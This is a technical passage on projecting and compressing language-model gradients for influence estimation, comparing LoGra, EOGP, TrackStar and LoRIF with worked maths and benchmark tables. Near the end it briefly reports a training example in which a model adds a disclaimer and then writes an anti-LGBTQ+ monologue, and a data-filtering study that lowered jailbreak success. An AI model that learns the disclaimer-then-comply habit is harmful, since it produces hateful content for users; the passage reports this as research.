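LoGra's projection keeps every combination of its chosen input and output eigenvectors. In a table of all pairs, this is always a rectangle. The pairs with the largest eigenvalues need not form one. Suppose the inputs have eigenvalues 12, 3 and 1, and the outputs have 6, 5, 4 and 1:

| | Output 6 | Output 5 | Output 4 | Output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input 12** | 72 | 60 | 48 | 12 |
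| **Input 3** | 18 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| **Input 1** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The four largest values, 72, 60, 48 and 18, add up to 198, or 77% of the total of 256. Keeping the top two eigenvectors on each side gives 72 + 60 + 18 + 15 = 165, or 64%. Keeping only the first input with all four outputs gives 192, or 75%, and no other rectangle of four cells reaches 198 either.

Damping makes the difference smaller. With λ set to a tenth of the average eigenvalue, or about 2.1, the factors μ/(μ + λ) add up to 3.79 for the best four pairs and 3.71 for the two-by-two square, so restricting the choice to a rectangle would by itself lose little here.

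Choosing directions separately for each side can lose much more of the gradient energy when the eigenvalues aren't products. In the layer with two examples, all the gradient energy lies in two pairs on the diagonal of the table, and a rectangle of two cells captures at most half of it. With one dimension per side, LoGra's PCA initialisation would keep input 1 and output 2, and every projected gradient would be zero. A random projection would almost certainly keep some of the signal.

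### The best linear compression for unknown queries

Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, drop the rectangle requirement and ask which k numbers per training example best preserve the influence scores of future queries. They allow any linear compression of the training gradients, paired with any linear transformation of the query. Their proof has three steps.

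1. Multiply both gradients by (H + λI)^(−1/2), which divides the coordinate along each eigenvector by √(μ + λ). This is called half-whitening, because each gradient receives half of the inverse curvature. If t is the half-whitened training gradient and u is the half-whitened query, the influence score is u·t. Any compressed score has the form u·(Rt), where R is a matrix of rank at most k.
2. The error is therefore u·(t − Rt). Among all queries for which u has length at most one, the worst is the one parallel to t − Rt, and its error is the length of t − Rt.
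3. Minimising the average squared worst-case error thus means reconstructing the vectors t from k dimensions with the smallest average squared error. By a classical theorem, PCA does exactly this.

The optimal method is to store the top k PCA coordinates of each half-whitened training gradient and take their dot product with the same coordinates of the query. The remaining error is the sum of the discarded PCA eigenvalues.

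If the training gradients' second moments equal H, these eigenvalues are again the damping factors μ/(μ + λ), and PCA keeps the directions with the highest curvature. This makes LoGra's argument about damping precise. Without damping, all the eigenvalues would be 1, so every choice of k directions would be equally good.

The guarantee covers only the size of the errors in the scores, not the order of the ranking or agreement with retraining. It takes the curvature matrix as given and assumes the worst query for each training example separately, while real queries tend to resemble the training data. A method fitted to a known set of queries could do better on those queries.

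### EOGP

PCA on full gradients is infeasible for a large model, so Heo and colleagues approximate it in two stages. They call the method eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection (EOGP).

In the first stage, the software picks the m pairs of eigenvectors with the largest EK-FAC eigenvalues in each layer, wherever they lie in the table, and half-whitens the gradient's coordinates along them. For the large models, m is 262,144, or 1.6% of the directions in a 4,096-wide square layer. In the second stage, PCA reduces these m coordinates to k, using the correlations between coordinates that EK-FAC ignores. No other k-dimensional subspace of the m directions reconstructs the half-whitened gradients better, so by this measure PCA does at least as well as keeping the top k EK-FAC pairs. EOGP then stores only the sign of each coordinate, plus one number per layer for their average size, but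 keeps the query's coordinates at full precision.

Heo and colleagues first tested EOGP against retraining, using GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, where an uncompressed gradient takes 162 MB. At 96 KB per example, EOGP had a higher LDS than LoGra, FactGraSS and LoRIF had at 1,536 KB. At 384 KB, it came close to K-FAC with uncompressed gradients. Retraining without EOGP's highest-ranked examples also raised perplexity more than retraining without those chosen by the other compression methods.

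The other methods stored 16 bits per coordinate, so their 1,536 KB held about 768,000 coordinates, the same number as 96 KB of one-bit signs. The 16-fold saving therefore comes entirely from storing one bit per coordinate. EOGP's choice of directions and its treatment of curvature more than make up for the lost precision.

One-bit storage works better for some methods than for others. On GPT-2, Heo and colleagues correlated each method's one-bit scores with its 16-bit scores. The median correlation was between 0.89 and 0.92 for EOGP and about 0.82 for LoRIF. For LoGra with PCA, it fell from 0.75 at 12 KB to −0.36 at 96 KB. A plausible reason is that half-whitening makes the coordinates more equal in size, so replacing their sizes with a common one changes them less.

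The larger test used versions of the language model OLMo 2 with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on conversations. Each method ranked 1,000 training conversations for each of 100 queries. Retraining would have taken too much compute at this scale, so Heo and colleagues measured agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC, both over the whole ranking and among its top 20 examples. EOGP agreed with EK-FAC better than the other methods did at equal storage. With less than 16 KB per example, it was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much.

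These results measure how closely EOGP reproduces EK-FAC, and only indirectly how well it predicts the effect of removing data. The indirect evidence is fairly good. Across 28 configurations on GPT-2, LDS had a rank correlation of 0.95 with agreement on the top 20 and 0.84 with agreement over the whole ranking. EOGP has an advantage because it uses the same curvature as the reference, but LoGra and FactGraSS still matched the reference less closely on the 7B model when given that curvature. A bigger limitation is the pool of 1,000 candidates, where the top 20 are the top 2%. In a corpus of millions, they would be a far smaller fraction, and small scoring errors could displace them more easily.

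The storage figures also leave out the matrices that all the examples share. For the 32B model with 2,048 coordinates per layer, each example's gradient takes up 116 KB instead of 62 GB. But the second stage needs a PCA matrix of about 1.07 GB for each of the 448 layers, or 481 GB in total, on top of the EK-FAC eigenvectors. The compressed gradients take up more space than the PCA matrices only when there are more than about 4.2 million examples. For a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, the gradients would take up 12 GB and the PCA matrices 40 times as much. Reducing k to 256 coordinates per layer shrinks the matrices to 60 GB. Heo and colleagues also offer a variant, EOGP-R, that replaces the PCA with a structured random projection and so needs no PCA matrices.

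The extra work hardly affects speed. On one B200 GPU, building the store for the 32B model took 0.247 seconds per example with EOGP and 0.278 with LoGra. Fitting the PCA took another 18 minutes, and neither figure includes fitting the curvature.

### Curvature in the projected space

LoGra handles curvature differently. It first projects the gradients to k numbers per layer and then measures the curvature of what remains. If p is a projected gradient, the curvature matrix is the average of ppᵀ over the training examples, and the score is

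p_queryᵀ (average of ppᵀ + λI)⁻¹ p_train

This matrix includes every correlation between the kept coordinates, so it needs neither K-FAC's independence assumption nor its eigenvectors. Choe and colleagues think this is one reason LoGra comes close to EK-FAC's accuracy despite discarding most of the gradient.

The drawback is the size of the matrix, which is k by k for each layer. With r dimensions per side, k is r², so the matrix has r⁴ entries:

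| Dimensions per side | k | Entries per layer | Memory in single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 67 MB |
| 128 | 16,384 | 268 million | 1.1 GB |
| 256 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | 17 GB |

The curvature matrices for the 96 layers of Llama3-8B that LoGra tracks take up 6.4 GB with 64 dimensions per side and 1.6 TB with 256. Inversion time grows with k³, and k is 16 times as large at 256 as at 64, so each inversion takes about 4,096 times as long, while the gradient store grows only 16-fold. The curvature matrices can therefore become the limit before disk space for the gradients does, unless the software approximates them, for example with the truncated singular value decomposition that Li and colleagues use.

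A large k also needs enough data to estimate the curvature. The 4,656 WikiText sequences that Hu and colleagues used can determine the curvature in at most 4,656 directions per layer. With 128 dimensions per side, at least 11,728 of the 16,384 directions would have no measured curvature, and their weight in the score would depend on λ alone.

### Whether to correct before or after projecting

Heo and colleagues tested whether to apply curvature before or after projection on the 7B model. They half-whitened the gradients with EK-FAC before applying LoGra's or FactGraSS's projection, and compared this with the original methods, which fit the curvature after projecting. The original order generally agreed better with EK-FAC, which is surprising because the half-whitened versions used EK-FAC's own curvature. They suggest that a curvature matrix fitted after projection accounts for the variances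 and correlations of the coordinates that were kept.

The mathematics of random projection supports this. After half-whitening, the full score is a plain dot product, and projecting the two vectors adds noise that the method never removes. Fitting the curvature after projection can remove distortion. If all the gradients, including the query's, lay in a space of at most k dimensions, a typical random projection would stretch and skew that space without losing any dimensions. The curvature matrix would be distorted in the same way, so its inverse would cancel the distortion exactly. Real gradients spread over more than k dimensions and the score includes damping, so the cancellation is only partial. It is strongest for the large components that random projection preserves.

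EOGP half-whitens first and still does better than both because its directions aren't random. The finding is therefore a reason to test half-whitening with a random projection before using the combination, but not a reason to avoid half-whitening in general.

### TrackStar's corrections

TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, makes a correction at both points. It computes each gradient's representation in four steps:

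1. Divide each entry of the gradient by √V, where V is the optimiser's running estimate of that entry's average square.
2. Apply a random two-sided projection with 64 dimensions per side.
3. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is the curvature matrix of the projected gradients.
4. Divide the result by its length.

The first step shrinks the unusually large gradients of a few weights before the projection mixes them with the rest. To keep R manageable, Chang and colleagues divide the model into eight groups of layers and treat attention and feed-forward weights separately. This gives 16 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, which together have a sixteenth as many entries as a single 65,536 by 65,536 matrix.

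They also mix R with a second matrix, computed from the query gradients, to reduce the weight of whatever the queries have in common. Their queries are facts in a fixed template, such as "is located in the following country", and without this change the top results tended to match the template instead of the fact. They give the query matrix a weight of 0.90 or 0.99, depending on the training data, so that it dominates in roughly the top 1,000 of the 65,536 components.

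To see which corrections matter, Chang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model search 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for 5,415 facts. In the table, the retrieval score is the average of one divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact:

| Corrections | Retrieval score | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| Unit length | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| Unit length, R | 0.290 | +0.85% |
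| Unit length, √V | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| Unit length, √V, R | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| Unit length, √V, mixed R | 0.365 | +0.90% |

Scaling to unit length helped most, because otherwise a few examples with very large gradients rank highly for every query. Once R was included, dividing by √V made almost no difference. Someone who already fits a curvature matrix after projection could probably skip the optimiser statistics, at least for this kind of task. The mixed R improved retrieval considerably but raised the tail-patch score only slightly, and using it requires knowing what kind of queries to expect.

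### When a rescaling works on each side separately

Like other entry-by-entry rescalings, dividing by √V generally requires the full gradient. The exception is when V factorises, meaning that V_ij = r_i·c_j for some list r with one number per output and some list c with one number per input. Then

G_ij/√V_ij = Σ_t (δ_ti/√r_i)(x_tj/√c_j)

and it is enough to divide the output gradients by √r and the activations by √c before projecting them as usual.

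A simple test is to pick any two rows and two columns of V and multiply the four values crosswise. The two products must be equal:

```
[ 1   4 ]    1 × 16 = 4 × 4     factorises: r = (1, 4), c = (1, 4)
[ 4  16 ]

[ 1   4 ]    1 × 1  ≠ 4 × 4     does not factorise
[ 4   1 ]
```

Whether V passes the test depends on the optimiser. Adam keeps a separate estimate for every weight, and these estimates generally fail. Chang and colleagues used Adafactor. Its standard form saves memory by keeping only one statistic per row and one per column of a weight matrix and multiplying them, so its estimates always pass. When V fails, a sum of a few products may still approximate 1/√V well. The software can then rescale and project both sides once for each product and add the results, so the amount of computation grows with the number of products.

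K-FAC's eigenvalues are products αβ, so without damping the software could half-whiten the activations and output gradients separately. Adding the damping term λ prevents this because αβ + λ generally doesn't factorise. For example, if both sides have eigenvalues 1 and 3 and λ is 1, the damped values are 2, 4, 4 and 10, which would factorise only if 2 × 10 equalled 4 × 4. EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues generally don't factorise even without damping. EOGP can therefore rotate each side into its eigenvector basis separately, but it has to multiply the two sides and sum over tokens before rescaling the coordinates.

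## Storing the projected gradients as low-rank factors

Even with better directions, every query has to be compared with every stored gradient. When Li and colleagues timed LoGra on GPT2-small with 1,000 queries, reading the gradient store from disk took about 96% of the time. Removing the curvature correction only shortened a run with 487 queries from 211 seconds to 210. Shrinking the store would therefore save much more time than speeding up the arithmetic. LoRIF shrinks it by keeping only a few outer products from each projected gradient.

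### Fitting a few outer products

For each layer and example, a two-sided projection produces a matrix S with k_out rows and k_in columns. LoRIF approximates it by

S ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_c v_cᵀ

and stores the vectors, which takes c(k_in + k_out) numbers instead of k_in·k_out. The exact factors from the backward pass have the same form, but with one pair of vectors per token. LoRIF sums over the tokens first and then fits c pairs to the sum, so the size of the result doesn't depend on the length of the sequence.

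The best c pairs, in the sense of the smallest squared error, come from the largest components of the singular value decomposition (SVD) of S. LoRIF finds them by power iteration, which multiplies a starting vector by S and Sᵀ in turn. Each round strengthens the largest component relative to the others:

```
S = [ 3  1 ]     start:     v = (1, 0)
    [ 1  3 ]     round 1:   u = Sv = (3, 1)      v = Sᵀu = (10, 6)
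                 round 2:   u = Sv = (36, 28)    v = Sᵀu = (136, 120)
```

The two entries of v are becoming equal, so v is turning towards (1, 1). The best single outer product is the matrix with 2 in every position, which LoRIF can store as u = (2, 2) and v = (1, 1). This matrix has 16 of S's 20 units of energy. Li and colleagues use eight rounds for one pair and sixteen for several pairs. If the two largest components are nearly equal, the iteration converges slowly, but then it matters little which one it finds.

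With 32 dimensions per side and c = 1, each layer takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024, a 16-fold saving. For a square S, the saving at c = 1 is half the number of dimensions per side. The factors take up less space than S only while c is below k_in·k_out/(k_in + k_out), which is 16 here. The same limit applies to the exact factors, with the number of tokens in place of c.

On OLMo-3-7B, the measured saving was about 20-fold, although most of the matrices have 32 dimensions on at least one side. The reason is that the feed-forward layers aren't square. The projection shortens both sides 128-fold, from 4,096 to 32 and from 11,008 to 86. Each transformer block has four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices:

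| Layers in one block | Full matrices | One outer product each |
|---|---|---|
| Four attention layers, 32 × 32 | 4,096 | 256 |
| Three feed-forward layers, 86 × 32 | 8,256 | 354 |
| Total | 12,352 | 610 |

The totals differ by a factor of 20.2. At two bytes per number, each training example's gradient takes 39 kB instead of 790 kB.

### The dot product of two factored gradients

The token-pair formula for the dot product of two gradients, which *dattri-LLM* uses for exact factors, also works for fitted ones. The sums now run over the c outer products of each gradient instead of over its tokens:

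⟨S, S′⟩ ≈ Σ_a Σ_b (u_a·u′_b)(v_a·v′_b)

Here a and b both run from 1 to c. The formula gives the exact dot product of the two approximations, so the only error comes from the outer products that LoRIF drops. Suppose a query has u′ = (1, 0) and v′ = (1, 2). Its dot product with the stored factors above is 2 × 3 = 6, while its dot product with the original S is 3 + 2 = 5.

At c = 1 and 32 dimensions per side, each comparison takes 65 multiplications instead of 1,024. However, the score becomes a product of two dot products, a form Pruthi and colleagues avoided because nearest-neighbour libraries can't search by it directly. This limitation doesn't affect LoRIF, which reads the whole store for each batch of queries.

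Grosse and colleagues also used low-rank gradients, but for the queries. Their method recomputes the training gradients, and it must hold all the query gradients in GPU memory while it processes the training data. A query gradient is a sum of at most as many outer products as the query has tokens. Applying the damped inverse curvature destroys this low-rank structure because it rescales each pair of eigenvectors separately. They found that 32 outer products were still enough to reproduce the influence scores of a 52-billion-parameter model with negligible error, so hundreds of queries could share one pass. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, this reduces the memory for each query gradient 64-fold. They didn't save training gradients to disk because loading full gradients would have been slower than recomputing them. LoRIF relies on projection to make loading faster than recomputing, and on low rank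 to speed up loading further.

### Curvature from a truncated SVD

A larger projection also needs a larger curvature matrix, with k² entries per layer. Li and colleagues avoid forming it. Let M be the matrix with one row of k numbers for each training example, so that the curvature is MᵀM. (This is a sum over examples instead of an average, which only changes the scale of λ.) A randomised version of the SVD, with three power iterations, finds the r directions w₁, …, w_r in which M has the most energy, along with their singular values σ₁, …, σ_r. With the directions as the columns of a matrix W and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ, the approximation is

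MᵀM ≈ W Σ² Wᵀ

The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverting a simple matrix plus a low-rank one, then gives the damped inverse:

(W Σ² Wᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) I − (1/λ²) W (Σ⁻² + (1/λ) I)⁻¹ Wᵀ

The matrix that remains to be inverted is diagonal, so inverting it is trivial. Placing the result between a query gradient p_q and a training gradient p_t gives the score:

(1/λ) [ p_q·p_t − Σ_i σ_i²/(σ_i² + λ) · (w_i·p_q)(w_i·p_t) ]

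This is a plain dot product minus a correction for each of the r strongest directions. The correction reduces the weight of direction i from 1/λ to 1/(σ_i² + λ), as the full inverse would. All other directions keep the weight 1/λ, as if they had no curvature. With λ = 1 and three directions whose σ² are 9, 1 and 0.1, the correct weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.91. Correcting only the first direction gives 0.1, 1 and 1. The error is small for the weakest direction, but the middle one gets twice the correct weight.

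The choice of λ therefore matters more than in LoGra. LoGra sets λ to a tenth of the average eigenvalue, while Li and colleagues used a tenth of the average over the top r eigenvalues. This value is larger, so fewer discarded directions have σ² above λ. They switched to half the average of all the eigenvalues in their public code because this was more stable as r varied. They also added an option that assigns the discarded directions a common curvature instead of none.

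Storing W instead of the full curvature matrix reduces memory from k² to k·r numbers per layer. In the largest projection used for GPT2-small, a feed-forward layer has k = 192 × 768 = 147,456 projected coordinates. Its full curvature matrix would take 87 GB in single precision, and GPT2-small has 24 such layers. With r = 4,096, W takes 2.4 GB per layer.

A fairly small r works even though the spectrum isn't very concentrated. The top 10% of directions hold 42–49% of the energy on GPT2-small, depending on the type of layer, and 36–43% on OLMo-3-7B. Li and colleagues point out that the corrections for weak directions are small because the factor σ²/(σ² + λ) is close to zero and the training gradients have little energy in those directions. With a 16-fold shortening on each side and one outer product per gradient, the LDS was 0.139 with a truncated SVD and 0.141 with the full curvature matrix.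 The truncated version took 2.9 seconds and the full version took 6.6.

### A larger projection at rank 1

Doubling the number of dimensions on each side quadruples the size of LoGra's store but only doubles the size of a store with one outer product per gradient. A fixed amount of disk space can therefore hold either a small projection in full or a much larger one at rank 1. The table compares these options on GPT2-small, with 232,585 training sequences of 512 tokens and 487 queries. "Shortening" is the factor by which the projection reduces each side:

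| Method | Shortening | Outer products | LDS | Store | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 8 | full matrix | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF | 4 | 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra | 16 | full matrix | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF | 4 | 1 | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 25.5 s |
| LoGra | 32 | full matrix | 0.137 | 35.9 GiB | 16.4 s |
| LoRIF | 16 | 1 | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s |
| EK-FAC | none | recomputed | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |

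In the two smaller pairs, LoRIF matches LoGra's accuracy with a store about a ninth of the size, and it is more accurate at equal size. FactGraSS had an LDS of 0.097 with a 16.6 GiB store and about 0.05 with a 4.1 GiB store, less than half of LoRIF's in each case.

One outer product holds only about a third of a projected gradient's energy on GPT2-small, so the larger projection has to make up for a substantial loss. With a fourfold shortening and r = 4,096, keeping one outer product instead of the full matrices reduced the LDS by 41%, from 0.353 to 0.207, but shrank the store from 2.2 TiB to 16.6 GiB. LoGra's 16-fold shortening loses about as much accuracy and still needs almost nine times as much space, probably because a random projection uses the same directions for every example, while u and v fit the individual gradient.

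Li and colleagues recommend making the projection as large as possible before adding outer products. On GPT2-small with r = 16,384, 16 outer products raised the LDS to 0.306 and 32 raised it to 0.343. The full matrices reached 0.388, which is within the margin of error of EK-FAC's 0.394, even though the projection keeps only a sixteenth of the coordinates. With enough disk space, a gradient store could therefore nearly match EK-FAC's accuracy, but rank 1 falls well short of it.

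The storage figures leave out the curvature matrices because their size doesn't depend on the number of examples, but these matrices are too large to ignore for a training set this small. With a fourfold shortening and r = 4,096, LoRIF's matrices W for all 48 layers take up about 81 GiB in single precision, five times as much as its gradient factors. LoGra's curvature matrices at the same accuracy take up about 10 GiB. Including the matrices brings the totals to 98 GiB for LoRIF and 154 GiB for LoGra, which reduces LoRIF's advantage from almost ninefold to about 1.6-fold. With 32 outer products and r = 16,384, LoRIF would take up more space than LoGra, about 835 GiB against 734 GiB. The saving at the lowest accuracy is mostly unaffected.

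Query times also shrink less than the store, because computation becomes the bottleneck again once the store is small enough. At LoGra's reading speed, loading 16.6 GiB would take about six seconds, so most of the 25.5-second query must be spent on something else, probably the curvature correction. With full matrices in the store, raising r from 4,096 to 16,384 increased the query time from 932 to 1,548 seconds, even though the amount of gradient data stayed the same.

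### Models with 7 and 70 billion parameters

The curvature matrices are a minor expense in the larger experiments, where r is 256 or 512 and there are millions of training examples. Li and colleagues used the public fine-tuning data of OLMo-3-7B (2.2 million examples) and Apertus-70B (3.8 million). The queries were the models' own answers to 1,000 prompts from another dataset, and only the answer tokens counted towards the loss. Each LoRIF gradient has one outer product:

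| Model and method | Shortening | Tail-patch score | Store | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | 128 | 0.546% | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 128 | 0.495% | 81 GiB | 36 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 16 | 0.986% | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra | 512 | 0.177% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 256 | 0.262% | 334 GiB | 223 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 64 | 0.391% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

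On OLMo-3-7B, replacing full matrices with one outer product at the same projection lowered the tail-patch score by 9%, with overlapping error margins. The loss was much larger on GPT2-small, even though the two models' gradients are about equally concentrated. This may be because the tail-patch score depends only on the top eight examples for each query, so errors in the middle of the ranking affect it less than they affect the LDS, which depends on all the examples. Using some of the saved space for a larger projection raised the tail-patch score by 80%.

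Part of LoRIF's lead on Apertus-70B comes from a very coarse baseline. LoGra used a 512-fold shortening, which leaves only 16 of 8,192 dimensions, because a 256-fold shortening would have quadrupled its store to almost 8 TB, too much for the server's 7 TB disk. The two models' scores aren't comparable, because the Apertus test used the top 48 examples and a different learning rate.

Li and colleagues also used the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate, from 1 to 5, how relevant the top-ranked training example was to each query. On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF averaged 3.04 and LoGra 2.49. On Apertus-70B, they averaged 2.91 and 2.24, and 16% of LoRIF's examples were completely irrelevant, compared with 41% of LoGra's. These ratings measure relevance, not influence. Retrieval by similarity of internal representations, which ignores gradients, averaged 2.83 on OLMo-3-7B, higher than LoGra, but its tail-patch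 score was only 0.144%.

One example ranked first for many OLMo-3-7B queries under both gradient methods, but not under representation similarity. In it, a user asks for a monologue attacking LGBTQ+ people, framed as fiction from an alternate future. The response raises safety concerns, adds a disclaimer and then complies. The queries were about other sensitive subjects, such as the psychological effects of verbal abuse. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying. They didn't retrain the model without the example, so this remains a hypothesis.

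### Retraining without selected examples

For GPT2-small, they also checked the scores against the effects of actually removing training sequences. They took 1,024 training sequences, picked 50 at random before computing any scores, and left each one out in turn. To average out training noise, they repeated this with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Runs with the same seed shared initial weights and data order. The mean rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra.

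The 95% intervals don't overlap, but they reflect only the choice of queries, and another set of 50 sequences might give a different gap. LoRIF was run with fourfold shortening and 32 outer products, so the test supports the storage-heavy version of the method and doesn't show how well rank 1 works.

A second experiment used the full training set and removed the highest-ranked examples for each of ten queries. Removing the top 25% raised perplexity by 13.1 with LoRIF's ranking and 12.7 with LoGra's. For smaller removals from the top, the difference between the two was within the margin of error. Removing the lowest-ranked 10% lowered perplexity by 2.65 with LoRIF's ranking and 2.50 with LoGra's. In this experiment, both rankings separated helpful from harmful data about equally well.

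### Combining masks with low-rank storage

Masks save time in computing the projected gradients and LoRIF saves space in storing them, so the two can work together. On GPT2-small, Li and colleagues replaced LoRIF's random projection with FactGraSS's masks, left out the final sparse transform, and timed the projection, the multiplication of the two sides and the fitting of one outer product:

| Projection | 16.6 GiB store | 4.1 GiB store |
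|---|---|---|
| Dense random matrices | LDS 0.207, 0.57 ms | LDS 0.139, 0.28 ms |
| Random masks | LDS 0.199, 0.41 ms | LDS 0.126, 0.21 ms |
| Learned masks | LDS 0.207, 0.41 ms | LDS 0.114, 0.21 ms |

The masks barely reduced accuracy with the larger projection but reduced it noticeably more with the smaller one, where the learned masks did worst. The times are per training example and exclude the model's forward and backward passes. Computing and storing the gradients takes about 4.5 milliseconds per example in total at the larger size, so the masks would speed up that stage by less than 4%.

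### Preparation time and limits

LoRIF still needs a gradient for every training example, and computing these takes up most of the preparation time. For OLMo-3-7B on one H200 GPU, preparation took 68 hours with LoGra and between 68 and 72 hours with LoRIF, depending on the projection. For Apertus-70B on two GPUs, it took 180 hours with LoGra and up to 200 with LoRIF. Fitting one outer product per gradient adds very little time, but fitting 32 and computing a large SVD adds a lot. The most accurate LoRIF configuration on GPT2-small took six hours to prepare, compared with 37 minutes for LoGra. Its queries are also slower than LoGra's, so it never recovers the extra preparation time.

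For the other configurations, the time saved on queries eventually makes up for the longer preparation. This takes about 46 batches of 1,000 queries in the most accurate OLMo-3-7B configuration. On Apertus-70B, it takes 25 batches with the smaller store and 295 with the larger one.

To limit the preparation time, Li and colleagues cut the OLMo examples to 1,024 tokens and the Apertus examples to 512. The scores therefore omit influence from the later parts of long examples, such as the end of a chain of reasoning. Both large experiments cover only fine-tuning data. Pretraining corpora are far larger, and nobody has yet tested whether rank 1 is still enough to find the right examples in them.

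In their work on curvature, Heo and colleagues found LoRIF less accurate than EOGP, but they ran LoRIF with r = 256 throughout. Li and colleagues also used 256 for OLMo-3-7B, but used between 2,048 and 16,384 in their main GPT2-small experiments, so the GPT-2 comparison may understate what LoRIF can do.

*Follow the Gradient* uses a variant called SimpleLoRIF, which drops the curvature correction, keeps one outer product per gradient, and backpropagates through only the last four transformer blocks. With a 600-million-parameter model, SimpleLoRIF processed all 939,343 examples of the fine-tuning dataset Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. The researchers then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses and trained other models on the rest. For Qwen 3 1.7B, the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack fell from 47.7% to 37%. With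 a filter that used a language model to judge each example's text, the rate was 47.3%.

They argue that the correction is unnecessary because they only need to rank the examples. But curvature changes the ranking as well as the size of the scores, which is why the LDS on GPT2-small fell so sharply without the correction. The plain dot product may be good enough for finding a fifth of a dataset that resembles a broad set of unsafe responses, because that task is much coarser than predicting the effect of individual examples. The projection dimension also had little effect in their tests, whereas Li and colleagues measured large gains. The paper doesn't include a dataset filtered with the curvature correction, so the effect of dropping the correction on this task is unknown.

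## How the rankings compare with dense projection

Dense and two-sided projections both give the correct dot product on average. But a two-sided projection uses far fewer random numbers, so its result in any single draw can be further from that average, which may change how it ranks the training examples.

### The variance of a projected gradient

The squared length of a gradient is its dot product with itself. A dense Gaussian projection to k numbers estimates it with a relative variance of exactly 2/k, a classical result that Rakhshan and Rabusseau (2020) recover as a special case in *Tensorized Random Projections*. At k = 4,096, the typical relative error is therefore √(2/4,096), or 2.2%, for any gradient.

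With a two-sided projection the error depends on the gradient. Take a single token first, so that G = δxᵀ. The projected squared length is the squared length of P_out δ times the squared length of P_in x. Each of these comes from a small dense projection, with relative variance 2/k_out or 2/k_in. The two are independent, so the average square of their product, relative to the square of its mean, is

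(1 + 2/k_in)(1 + 2/k_out)

Subtracting 1 leaves a relative variance of 2/k_in + 2/k_out + 4/k. With 64 dimensions per side, this is 0.063, so the typical error is 25%.

For a whole sequence, write G as a sum of outer products of orthogonal directions, weighted by its singular values s₁, s₂ and so on. Gaussian matrices have the same distribution in any rotated coordinate system, so these directions turn into independent Gaussian vectors: u₁, u₂, … on the output side and v₁, v₂, … on the input side. The projected squared length is

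Σ_i Σ_j s_i s_j (u_i·u_j)(v_i·v_j)

Squaring this gives products of four singular values. Most of them average to zero, and three kinds remain:

```
same direction four times        s_i⁴       × (1 + 2/k_in)(1 + 2/k_out)
(i,i) with (j,j), i ≠ j          s_i² s_j²  × 1
(i,j) with (i,j) or (j,i)        s_i² s_j²  × 2/k
```

Adding these up, subtracting the squared mean and dividing by it gives

relative variance = 2/k + (1/r)(2/k_in + 2/k_out + 2/k)

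where r = (Σ s_i²)² / Σ s_i⁴ is the effective rank of the gradient. A single outer product has r = 1, and a gradient with sixteen equal singular values has r = 16. Unequal singular values lower r. Two directions with 90% and 10% of the energy, for example, have an effective rank of only 1.2.

The first term, 2/k, is the error of a dense projection, and the rest is the price of the structure. For 64 dimensions per side:

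| Effective rank | Relative error | Dense projection with the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 32 numbers |
| 4 | 13% | 123 numbers |
| 16 | 7% | 452 numbers |
| 128 | 3% | 2,040 numbers |

A score compares two different gradients, and the noise added by projecting each side separately depends on how the two resemble each other. Suppose two single-token gradients have length one and a true dot product of zero. If both their activations and their output gradients are orthogonal, the projected dot product has variance 1/k, the same as for a dense projection. If the activations are identical and only the output gradients are orthogonal, the variance is 1/k_out + 2/k. With 64 dimensions per side, the typical error is then 0.13, compared with 0.016 for a dense projection. The extra noise therefore affects training examples that match the query on only one side.

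Some of the error does not affect the ranking. If every example had the same activation, an error in its projected length would multiply all the scores by the same factor.

### Short sequences, long sequences and many layers

The effective rank can't exceed the number of tokens, so the extra error from projecting each side separately is largest for single vectors and very short texts. Long sequences can have a high effective rank but need not. Li and colleagues' measurements of how much energy the largest components hold imply that the harmonic mean of the effective rank, which the formula uses, is at most about 6 for the attention layers of GPT2-small and 10 for its feed-forward layers. For Apertus-70B, the limits are about 2 and 3. They measured gradients after projection, so the original gradients may have somewhat higher ranks. At these effective ranks, the error with 64 dimensions per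 side is between 8% and 18% per layer, so even sequences of several hundred tokens have a good part of the extra error.

Summing over layers reduces the relative error because each layer has its own random matrices, so the errors partly cancel. If 96 layers contribute equally to the squared length, the error falls by a factor of √96, from 25% to 2.6% in the worst case. The error of a dense projection of each layer falls by the same factor, from 2.2% to 0.23%, so dense projection remains about eleven times as accurate. The errors cancel less when a few layers dominate. If one layer with r = 1 contributes half of the squared length, the total error can't fall below about 13%.

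### Theory of Kronecker-structured projections

Much of the extra error comes from reusing the same 64 rows on each side. Rakhshan and Rabusseau studied a projection in which each of the k directions is still a single outer product but has its own pair of random vectors. For a matrix, their formula gives a relative variance of (2 + 6/r)/k. At k = 4,096 and r = 1, the error is 4.4%, compared with 25% for the two-sided projection. But this projection needs 4,096 random vectors per side instead of 64. For 512 tokens in a 4,096-wide layer, it takes about 17 billion multiplications, over 60 times as many as the two-sided projection.

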